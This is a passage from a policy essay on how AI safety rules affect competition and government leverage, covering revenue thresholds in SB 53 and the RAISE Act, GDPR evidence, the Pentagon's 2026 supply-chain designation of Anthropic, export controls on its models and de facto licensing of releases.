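A fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue than of a large one's. Suppose a rule costs each company $5 million a year. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05 percent of it on compliance, which its investors would hardly notice. A company with $10 million would spend 50 percent, and would probably leave the market or never enter it. SB 53 and the RAISE Act avoid this result by reserving their heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The table applies the illustrative $5 million cost with and without such a threshold.

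| Yearly revenue | Share paid if the rule covers everyone | Share paid if the rule starts above $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 50% | 0 |
| $100 million | 5% | 0 |
| $499 million | 1% | 0 |
| $501 million | 1% | 1% |
| $10 billion | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The threshold spares the companies least able to pay, but it makes the cost jump from nothing to $5 million as soon as a developer's revenue passes $500 million. If a developer keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar as profit, it needs another $25 million in revenue to recover that cost. If it expected to finish the year between $500 million and $525 million, it would therefore do better to stop at $500 million, perhaps by delaying a contract until January. It could not avoid the cost by splitting in two, because both acts count the revenue of affiliates.

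For frontier developers this incentive is probably weak. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months, according to its chief executive in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). At $7 billion a year, $25 million is less than a day and a half of sales, and no company growing that fast would hold back to save $5 million. Such growth does expose a different weakness in the acts. Their duties are based on revenue in the previous calendar year, so a developer could have billions in sales and still have only a small company's duties until January.

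Revenue is also an imperfect measure of danger, since a well-funded laboratory could train a very capable model before selling anything. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) nevertheless published a case for applying frontier rules to large developers rather than to particular models or uses. This approach does not regulate startups that build products on another developer's model.

The 50 percent figure exaggerates the problem at the frontier, because a company with $10 million in revenue cannot train a frontier model without a great deal of outside money. A single fast chip would take about 28 million hours to reach the acts' compute threshold. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that is about $56 million, excluding engineers' pay and failed experiments. Compliance at $5 million would add about 9 percent. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argue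 that high training costs and low running costs already push the market for the most capable models towards natural monopoly, in which one company can serve everybody more cheaply than several can, but they expected intense competition behind the frontier. Fixed compliance costs could therefore do more damage through laws on everyday uses of AI, which may cover companies that never train a large model.

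### What happened after Europe's privacy law

SB 53 took effect less than a year ago, too recently to measure its effect on competition. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a law on the use of personal data, offers a longer record because regulators began enforcing it on May 25, 2018. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) studied how it affected the outside vendors that websites use to sell advertising, host videos or count visitors. They visited more than 27,000 leading websites repeatedly during 2018, through a connection that made them look like a French user, and recorded which vendors each site used.

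One week after enforcement began, the sites were using 15 percent fewer vendors. They were more likely to keep the biggest ones, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17 percent, and Google and Facebook gained share. By the end of 2018, both overall changes had disappeared. But in advertising, concentration rose by 25.3 percent in the first week and was still 6.3 percent above its old level at the end of the year, according to the longer working-paper version by Johnson and colleagues.

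The short-run figures are more reliable than the later ones. Three-quarters of the drop in vendor use came within two days around the deadline, which is hard to explain any other way. The recovery is harder to interpret, because websites had been adding vendors for years and the researchers had no clean group of unaffected sites for comparison. Regulators fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, so some sites may have stopped worrying about enforcement. The study measured market shares, so it cannot show whether prices rose.

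Other research mostly agrees that the GDPR burdened small firms more than large ones. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews estimates that technology companies' profits fell by 2.1 percent, and that companies stored 26 percent less data while their production costs rose by at most 0.6 percent. It treats the shift from small firms to large ones as the most reliable finding. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) describes interviews with 12 practitioners, in which compliance seemed manageable for large organisations but a serious strain for small ones. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) also found small websites vulnerable, but the effect on traffic did not shrink steadily as sites got bigger.

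These studies make it plausible that an AI law could favour large companies, but their percentages can't be applied to AI laws because the GDPR's main duties cover companies of every size, while the frontier acts exempt smaller developers from most duties. The vendor study also found a mechanism other than fixed cost. Websites chose which vendors to drop, and they may have seen a well-known vendor as the safer legal choice. A hospital might favour a large AI developer for the same reason if a court could hold the hospital responsible for the model's mistakes. SB 53 puts its duties on developers, so it gives customers little reason to favour large ones.

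### Publication, audits, liability and licensing

A duty to publish safety information is probably the lightest burden for an entrant, which must pay to write the documents but can read its rivals' first and borrow from them. Rules that dictate what the documents must contain pose a greater risk to entrants. Dickinson argues that dominant technology companies promote their own internal methods as "best practices", knowing that competitors with fewer resources or different designs will struggle to match them. The frontier acts reduce this risk by letting each developer write its own framework.

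Audits cost more and are harder to scale down for small companies. An auditor needs to understand the model whether it has a thousand users or a billion, so a startup may pay nearly as much to audit its only model as a large company pays for each of its models. A shortage of qualified auditors would make this worse, because the largest customers could book them first. But an audit can also help an unknown company by giving buyers a reason to trust it.

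Liability works differently, since a developer pays damages only after someone suffers harm. A company with few users will usually have fewer victims, so the damages it can expect to pay grow with its business. A startup may even have an advantage. If it has $10 million in assets and its model causes $1 billion in damage, it can lose only the $10 million, while a richer rival would have to pay far more. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof", and liability gives it too little reason to be careful. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds little evidence of this problem among the major AI developers. A legislature could address it among small developers by requiring insurance, but they would owe premiums before they had earned anything, and insurers might charge a lot to cover a company with no track record.

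Licensing is harder on new companies than other rules are, because they cannot sell while they wait for approval. Suppose a startup spends $8 million a month and a licence takes six months. The delay costs it $48 million, almost ten times the compliance cost in the earlier example, while established companies keep selling models that are already approved. Those companies can also lobby the official who grants licences to refuse a newcomer, and government control over releases is no longer hypothetical after the events of 2026. A size threshold would help here too, but supporters of licensing are often worried about the capable newcomers it would exempt.

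### Sacks and Anthropic

The argument over entry barriers became a public quarrel in October 2025. Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, had published an essay saying he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. On October 14 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and the White House's AI adviser, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", as Lee (2025) reports in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*. Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

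Amodei replied a week later that Anthropic preferred one federal standard to a patchwork of state laws, but had supported SB 53 because AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress. He wrote that the company had also proposed an early version of the $500 million exemption to protect startups, and that harming them would make no sense for Anthropic because tens of thousands of them were its customers.

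The exemption is the best part of this answer because, at least for SB 53, it removes most of the fixed cost on which Sacks's accusation depends. The point about customers is weaker, since Anthropic could want many startups as customers and very few as competitors. A startup that builds a legal assistant on Claude, Anthropic's model, pays Anthropic, while one that trains its own model may take business away from it.

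Sacks's claim about responsibility goes too far. Most state AI laws concern uses that have little to do with Anthropic's warnings, and Newsom's academic advisers had recommended an approach much like SB 53's. The charge of fear-mongering is harder to test because it concerns motive. Motive may matter less than either side supposed, since Anthropic could sincerely believe its warnings and still gain from the laws that follow. In a well-known theory of regulation, Baptists support a ban on Sunday liquor sales on moral grounds while bootleggers profit from it. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists.

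Sacks's allies and critics also had financial interests. Nolan (2025) notes in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Hoffman, who defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys", is a partner at an investment firm that holds a stake in the company. Investors in AI startups gain if lawmakers do not regulate them.

### What the developers asked for

The companies' lobbying is better evidence than their descriptions of one another. Nolan reports that Anthropic was the only major laboratory to back SB 53, and OpenAI opposed it. In August 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had a safety agreement with a federal agency or had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. That would have suited OpenAI, which already had a federal testing agreement. The lack of support from most large developers suggests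 that the act was not a scheme to protect them all.

A scheme to help Anthropic alone is more plausible, since a company that already publishes a detailed safety policy gains when the law makes its rivals do the same. But OpenAI and Google had also published such policies, so the law probably added little to their costs.

Anthropic was less enthusiastic about the RAISE Act. In June 2025 Clark criticised the original bill as too broad and warned that its fines could endanger smaller companies. A company trying to burden startups would have had little reason to raise that objection, though Anthropic also had to worry about the fines itself. After Hochul signed the act, with the rewrite agreed, Anthropic and OpenAI both expressed support for it and asked for federal legislation.

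In Washington, Anthropic opposed the ten-year moratorium and asked for federal transparency standards and strict limits on exports of advanced chips. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* calls these export limits crucial to American leadership. The limits hold back Chinese developers that compete with Anthropic, so they help the company more obviously than SB 53 does. They also have a serious security rationale, and Amodei says Anthropic gave up revenue by refusing to serve companies under Chinese control.

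Two of OpenAI's requests to the federal government would have restricted competitors more directly than SB 53. In May 2023 Sam Altman proposed to a Senate subcommittee that an agency license the most capable models. Dickinson records that in March 2025 OpenAI urged the government to ban models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Altman had changed his position on licensing by May 2025, when he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. The clearest public requests for rules that would shut out rivals therefore came from a company Sacks did not accuse. Companies may ask for other things in private.

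### Open-weight models

A company that releases a model with open weights lets anyone download it, change it and run it on their own machines. Once people have copies, the company can't watch for misuse, block a user or withdraw the model, as the developer of a closed model can. It can still publish a safety framework and test the model before release. But a duty to monitor users, or to shut the model down in an emergency, would amount to a ban on open release for developers of any size. Strict liability for everything later users do could have the same effect, because no developer can estimate its liability for modifications it will never see.

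*The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) uses a game-theory model to show that moving safety duties from the company that builds a base model to the company that adapts it for a particular use can also go wrong. A badly designed minimum standard can lower overall safety, because the first company spends less on safety and relies on what the law requires of the second. With open weights, the second company may be a small firm paying to fix a problem that the original developer could have solved once for everyone. In the model, better-designed rules raise safety and can leave both companies better off.

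In July 2026, Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. US officials were considering action against Chinese open models. More than a hundred companies, including Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI, signed Microsoft's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argued that open weights create competition and spare smaller businesses from paying frontier prices for every task. They also admitted that developers can't control a model after releasing it and that modified versions are hard to trace. Many signatories have a commercial interest in open models. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to the people who run them.

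Anthropic did not sign, and Sacks and others again accused it of using safety to defend its business, Axios reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Amodei replied in a statement published by Anthropic that the company had never asked for such a ban. He conceded that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would protect Anthropic from competition, but said it would not stop criminals or foreign armies. He asked instead for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and would exempt less capable ones.

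Applying the same safety test to every model could still favor closed models over open ones. Suppose a regulator tests whether a determined user can get a model's help with a biological weapon. A closed model might pass because its developer filters every request, while an open model with the same abilities might fail because a user can remove the filter. The open model's developer would then lose a product, leaving the closed model's developer with less competition. This may be fair, since the open model would be easier to misuse. But the choice of test partly determines who can compete, so a regulator should be wary of letting closed developers write it. Amodei points to research on training methods that could make open models safer, which might eventually narrow the gap.

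### Metcalf's warning

In "AI Safety and Regulatory Capture", published in the journal *AI & Society* in August 2025, the University of Bonn philosopher Thomas Metcalf notes that AI safety regulation is popular among researchers, politicians and the public. Metcalf argues that regulations on new technology are prone to capture, in which powerful organisations use rules "to unjustly enrich themselves", and that AI is especially exposed because it changes quickly, companies know more than officials do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Captured safety rules would entrench those firms, block smaller developers and harm the public. Metcalf also reviews proposed remedies and finds them insufficient or underdeveloped, according to a summary on the Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI risk. The paper concludes by urging caution about regulation rather than opposing it.

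Critics can accept all three facts about AI and still reach a different conclusion. If companies know much more than officials, a law that forces them to disclose what they know directly addresses that gap. If a few firms hold most of the resources, much of the reason is the cost of training, which would remain without any safety law. Vipra and Korinek treat concentration as a reason to regulate, because customers cannot discipline a company that has few rivals. They also suggest that a company under less competitive pressure might spend more on safety. Rapid change may make rules obsolete, but it also helps outsiders overtake the leaders, as Kimi K3 nearly did.

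Whether capture leads to more regulation or less is also open to dispute. The interviews by Wei and colleagues and the news articles studied by Birhane and colleagues suggest that companies often use their influence to prevent or weaken laws, so hesitating to pass one may serve those companies. Metcalf could reply that lobbyists can weaken a law and still turn it against newcomers, by removing the duties that would cost their clients most and keeping those that newcomers would find hardest to meet.

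Metcalf's argument depends largely on the word "unjustly", so it needs a way to tell an unjust barrier from the ordinary cost of making a dangerous product safe. Food safety rules make restaurants buy refrigerators, which take a larger share of a small restaurant's revenue than of a hotel chain's, but few people consider this regulatory capture. A small AI developer whose model could help someone make a weapon may likewise owe the public the same safety test that Google does. People who disagree about how dangerous the models are will also disagree about which barriers are unjust.

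Metcalf published before Newsom signed SB 53, whose revenue threshold partly answers the pessimism about remedies. The threshold spares small developers most of the act's cost, and it had the support of one of the companies the act regulates. It would help less against a licensing system that covered every capable model, or a test that only closed models could pass, because neither barrier depends mainly on a company's revenue.

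## How governments can use safety powers to pressure AI companies

A licensing system that excludes small companies also gives officials leverage over the large ones. A developer that needs approval to release a model earns nothing from it until an official approves it, and that official may want something unrelated to safety. In 2026 the Trump administration used procurement law and export controls against Anthropic, and OpenAI limited a release at the government's request.

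### What a company will give up for consent

Suppose a developer expects a new model to earn $400 million a month after running costs, and an official can delay its release for six months without giving a reason. Suppose also that a rival will make the model obsolete on a fixed date, so the developer cannot recover the lost income later. Waiting would cost $2.4 billion, so the developer does better to accept any demand that costs less. The official might ask for stronger protection against hackers, but might equally ask the company to drop a lawsuit or change how its chatbot answers questions about the president.

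The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that government vetting of AI models would let an administration extract concessions from a laboratory by threatening to hold up its revenue. Early concessions may serve the public, but later ones could restrict what models say.

How much the official can extract depends on how long the delay can last. The table ignores legal fees.

| What the official can do | Expected delay | Most the developer would give up |
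|---|---|---|
| Wait six months, with no court review | 6 months | $2.4 billion |
| Refuse, but face a court after two months, where the developer has a 75% chance of winning | 3 months | $1.2 billion |
| Refuse in the same way, but under published criteria that raise the developer's chance to 95% | 2.2 months | $880 million |
| Stay silent, when silence counts as approval after one month | 1 month | $400 million |

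In the second row, the developer waits two months if it wins and six if it loses, for an average of three. Published criteria improve the developer's chances of winning because a judge can compare the refusal with them. A deadline addresses the case where an official never answers, which would otherwise leave the court with no decision to review.

These protections work better against large demands than small ones. Changing a chatbot's political answers might cost $5 million, and the developer would rather pay that than wait in any of the four cases. Even when the demand is large, the developer may not sue if the same official will judge its next model. An official also doesn't need to make a demand if the company can guess what the official wants.

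### The Pentagon's ultimatum

The first confrontation of 2026 arose from military procurement, not a safety law. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic's terms for the military barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) reconstructs what happened next.

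On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies. He said he might instead take Claude without the restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply essential goods. The two threats conflicted, since using the Act would treat Anthropic as indispensable rather than as a danger to national security.

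Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The formal finding that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk followed on March 3.

Anthropic did not give in, although the calculation above implies that it probably should have. It estimated that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and more than a hundred business customers told it they were worried. But the calculation does not account for conviction, and Amodei had said the company could not agree "in good conscience". Anthropic may also have expected the courts to help. It sued on March 9, and Lin blocked the measures on March 26, 27 days after Trump and Hegseth announced them.

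### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. Lin heard the challenge under section 3252, a military procurement provision that dates from a 2010 bill. Challenges under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that officials had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, which the First Amendment protects, and had given it no chance to respond before they acted. Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, and Lin held that a supplier does not become an adversary by arguing openly over a contract. The government conceded that no law authorised Hegseth's ban on military contractors dealing with Anthropic.

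Lin left the department free to buy its AI elsewhere. An earlier Lawfare analysis had likewise argued that the government did not need extraordinary powers to drop a supplier, because it could end contracts or decline to renew them under ordinary procurement law.

The sequence of events hurt the government's case. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote the four-page memo that justified the designation. He dated it March 2, three days after Hegseth had announced the designation. On March 4, after the formal finding, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. The government also changed its account of the danger. Michael first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation, but Anthropic showed that it cannot reach a model once the military has installed it. The government then argued that a future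 version might contain hidden changes.

On September 25, the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk under the 2018 act, accepting that kind of risk as sufficient. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

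The difference is partly due to the statutes. The 2018 act covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product, so the department did not need to show that Anthropic was an adversary. Frazier (2026) objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although Congress had other threats in mind, as its words suggest.

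The judges also saw the technology differently. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao, who later joined Katsas's opinion, called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Karen Henderson criticised Hegseth's decision at that hearing and later dissented. Unpredictability is a weak reason to exclude one supplier, because every large language model is unpredictable. The government conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its rivals, which leaves the government's distrust of Anthropic as the difference between them.

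An open refusal is poor evidence that a company would cheat in secret. But the D.C. Circuit had to decide only whether the department's fear was reasonable, and courts give the military considerable deference on such questions. When the court refused to suspend the designation in April, it weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against judicial interference during an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

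The government denies retaliating against Anthropic. It says it reacted to a contract refusal and would have done the same if the company had kept quiet. The April order offers some support, since the judges said the refusal prompted the designation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reprints the passage. Lin rejected the government's argument because Anthropic had kept the same restrictions for two years without trouble, and officials first mentioned a supply-chain risk after the dispute became public. Hegseth's announcement also attacked the company's "rhetoric", which suggests the dispute was not only about contract terms.

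The two rulings leave Anthropic only partly protected. The February directives remain blocked, although Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). The Pentagon may still remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work. That is why Michael could say after Lin's ruling, without defying the court, that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*).

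On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse writes in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court will probably agree, because the circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision when Morse wrote on November 20.

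### A voluntary order

Concern that Claude was too dangerous for the public was not central to the contract dispute, but such concern grew in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability. Trump planned to sign an order in May requiring a 90-day review before release, The Next Web reports, but scrapped it because it might slow American companies. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from Sacks and other technology leaders, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*.

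On June 2 Trump signed a milder version, Executive Order 14409. It directed officials to develop a classified assessment of models' hacking abilities and put the director of the National Security Agency in charge of deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". It also called for a voluntary framework under which developers could ask whether a model qualified, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help officials choose the "trusted partners" that would get it early.

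Those 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, so the public could wait longer. The order sets no limit on how long a model may stay with the partners before general release.

Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the classified process with the EU's AI Act, which has public criteria for its risk tiers. Secrecy makes sense here because a published hacking test could help attackers or let developers train their models to pass it. But it removes the protection in the table's third row, because a developer cannot show a judge that it met criteria it has never seen. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, officials may share assessments with developers where appropriate, which would help the developer more than the public.

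The order also states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (quoted in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*). Some supporters of regulation thought this was a mistake. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argued that the order created the framework for a workable system but failed to make it mandatory.

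### The June controls and GPT-5.6

Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that applied export controls to two new models, Mythos 5 and its publicly available version, Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) calls the result a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable 5. US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so blocking users abroad would not have been enough to comply, and a company that sells to the public cannot easily check every user's citizenship. Anthropic withdrew both models, including from American users, until July 1.

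On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said it did so at the government's request. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. According to the risk-intelligence firm RANE (2026), OpenAI also said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* collects these statements.

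Anthropic lost 19 days of sales, and OpenAI's wider launch came 12 days late. Delays of that length would cost a hypothetical developer earning $400 million a month about $250 million and $160 million respectively. But neither company could know at the start how long it would wait, and a company that feared a six-month delay had reason to concede far more than the actual delay cost.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

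Critics call the result de facto licensing because a model's release depends on government consent, although no law requires it. The label has support from both left and right, including the liberal Center for American Progress and the more conservative Foundation for American Innovation. The latter's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that a supposedly voluntary testing programme had become an involuntary preapproval system. Lee (2026) argues in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that GPT-5.6 helped settle whether the administration had singled out Anthropic or was making a policy for the whole industry.

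When OpenAI agreed to the government's request, it had just seen the government force a competitor's best models off the market, which the Center for American Progress reasonably treats as an implied threat. The administration can reply that companies often agree to such requests, and nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had refused. The July 8 decision is stronger evidence of pressure than the original request, because OpenAI would not have needed approval if it had been free to launch whenever it liked.

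A consistent practice is harder to establish from two cases. A licensing system normally has an application, a standard and a decision, and outsiders could see little of the application or the standard. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes a series of case-by-case interventions without clear rules, which may be more accurate than calling it licensing. Such interventions are also worse than licensing for a company trying to plan a release. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that some in the industry had begun to miss Biden-era regulation by late June.

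Trump's order had called for a framework that might have supplied the missing rules. It was due on August 1, and the administration reportedly finished it early that month but did not publish it. On August 3 a group of senators, including Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff and Mark Warner, wrote to demand answers. The law firm Spencer Fane complains that the government never invited public comment, as it would for an ordinary regulation. The campaign group Protect Democracy then sued to enforce a request for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

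By October, basic facts about the framework were still missing. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), a Lawfare article, lists three unknowns: which models the framework covers, who may see it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Adam Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress paper, so the two sources are not independent. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. The voluntary Accord that companies signed with Trump in September is separate and does not resolve these unknowns.

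### Caution or retaliation

The administration justified the June controls by arguing that Fable 5's safeguards might not hold and that Anthropic had responded to the government's concerns with "recklessness." The danger was real. Anthropic itself had warned about Mythos's hacking ability, and a model that helps people break into computer systems can do damage before a legislature can act. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the controls may have been legitimate and that another administration might have imposed them.

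Critics reply that the government acted without a known standard and against a company it was already fighting in court. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result an "arbitrary, post-hoc system", but notes that Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases. The administration had also disclaimed any licensing power ten days before it forced the models off the market.

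The charge of retaliation is much stronger for February than for June. In February, Hegseth issued an ultimatum, he and Trump publicly attacked Anthropic's politics, and a judge later examined the record and found retaliation. The evidence for June is mostly that the same government had behaved badly before. Two weeks later the administration also slowed OpenAI, which it was not fighting, and this weakens the June charge further. Agencies were also working with Anthropic on Mythos in the spring, so the hostility did not extend to the whole government.

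Critics can call the government's decisions arbitrary without showing that officials had a bad motive. If nobody outside the government knows what a model must do to pass, companies, courts and competitors cannot tell a careful decision from a spiteful one. The Center for American Progress points out that officials could choose one political party as a "trusted partner" before an election and leave out the other, or clear a company in which the president's family had invested while holding up its rival. No public evidence shows that either has happened, or that officials demanded anything unrelated to security from Anthropic or OpenAI in June.

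### What the law allows

A president cannot create a licensing system alone. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him the power. Just Security similarly argues that Trump could not lawfully have made the June framework mandatory, since the order invokes no statute that would allow it. These limits constrain formal orders more than requests, because a court has nothing to strike down when a company complies voluntarily.

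When an agency acts under a statute, the Administrative Procedure Act usually lets a court set aside a decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The agency must consider the important aspects of the problem and give its real reasons, supported by the evidence. Hegseth's designation failed this test in Lin's court, partly because his department never explained why less drastic measures would not work. Export controls are harder to challenge. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute behind Commerce's controls, exempts most decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, including its provisions on court review. A company can still bring constitutional claims, but it may be unable to challenge a decision just for being arbitrary. This gives officials strong leverage over companies, even when they use export controls in good faith.

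A separate line of cases covers jawboning, the legal term for officials informally pressuring a private party with an open or implied threat. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it found objectionable. It had no power to ban a book, but it thanked the distributors in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. Police officers then visited distributors. One distributor stopped selling the listed books, and the Supreme Court held that the scheme was unconstitutional censorship.

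In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the gun-rights group alleged that Maria Vullo, the head of New York's Department of Financial Services, had offered to overlook unrelated violations by the insurer Lloyd's if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that this conduct, if it occurred, violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but they may not threaten enforcement to punish its speech. An appeals court later held that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough at the time, so a plaintiff may establish the principle and still receive no compensation.

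Judge Lin cited *NRA v. Vullo* against the government's claim that its dispute with Anthropic was about business, not speech. In *Vullo*, the Supreme Court held that officials cannot coerce private parties in order to punish or suppress views the government disfavors. The case also matters for state regulation, because New York has put its RAISE Act office in the Department of Financial Services, which Vullo once led. The same rule would apply if an official there hinted at a lenient reading of a company's safety framework in exchange for the company's silence.

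The GPT-5.6 case fits these precedents less well. Officials asked OpenAI to delay a product but, as far as anyone knows, did not ask it to say less or change what the model says. OpenAI would also have to prove that the request carried a threat, and after July 8 it had little reason to sue the people who would review its next model.

The answer might change if courts decided that publishing a model is speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court allowed a state to require advance approval of films only if the censor decided quickly, bore the burden of proof and faced prompt court review. Those conditions closely resemble the protections in the table. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether model weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should have First Amendment protections anyway.

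### Safety rules and official discretion

Opponents of regulation can take the events of 2026 as a warning about any government vetting. AEI, a free-market think tank, argues that industry standards adapt better than a licensing regime. On this view, a safety agency would give a vindictive administration another, stronger weapon, because the agency's authority would cover every release and have a firm basis in law.

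The argument has force against licensing but very little against disclosure laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which played no part in these events and give nobody the power to block a model. If both laws had been repealed in January, Hegseth and the Commerce Department could have done the same things. Meanwhile, the administration was trying to remove state AI laws, even though these laws set published duties and capped penalties that a company can plan for.

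A statute can leave an official with nearly as much leverage as no statute at all if its terms are loose enough. In the Pentagon's case, Hegseth acted under a law that Congress passed in 2018, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation because the definition was broad and the judges deferred to his judgment. Supporters of regulation tend to blame discretion without a statute, which is right about the unpublished framework but does not explain the Pentagon's case.

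If California's proposed emergency shutdown power let officials stop any model they considered dangerous, for as long as they liked, a future governor could use it to pressure AI companies, much as Hegseth tried to use his power. The governor would have much less leverage if a shutdown order required written evidence of a specific danger and expired within days unless a judge extended it.

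## How company influence and government power reinforce each other

Regulatory capture, in which officials serve companies, and government coercion, in which companies serve officials, can be part of the same exchange. An official who controls access to a market, a contract or valuable information can grant it to one company and deny it to another. The favoured company gains protection from its rivals and offers cooperation in return, such as early use of its models, technical advice or public praise.

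### What favour is worth

In "Rent Extraction and Rent Creation in the Economic Theory of Regulation" (1987), the economist and law professor Fred McChesney built on Stigler's account of politicians who sell favours to an industry. McChesney added that politicians can also threaten the industry with a costly rule and collect money or support for dropping it. Donations and meetings would look much the same in both cases, so they cannot show whether a company was buying a favour or paying to avoid harm.

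Suppose two developers each expect to earn $400 million a month from a new model. A statute with a published test would delay both by a month, costing each $400 million. If an official decides instead, the favoured developer launches immediately and the other waits three months. The one that waits loses $1.2 billion, while the favoured one gains an extra $300 million from customers who would otherwise have chosen its rival. Each developer would therefore make concessions worth up to $1.5 billion to be the favoured one. The threat of delay accounts for $1.2 billion of that, and protection from competition accounts for the other $300 million.

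Whether a developer likes this arrangement depends on q, its chance of being the favoured one. Before any concessions, its expected result in millions of dollars is

300q − 1,200(1 − q) = 1,500q − 1,200

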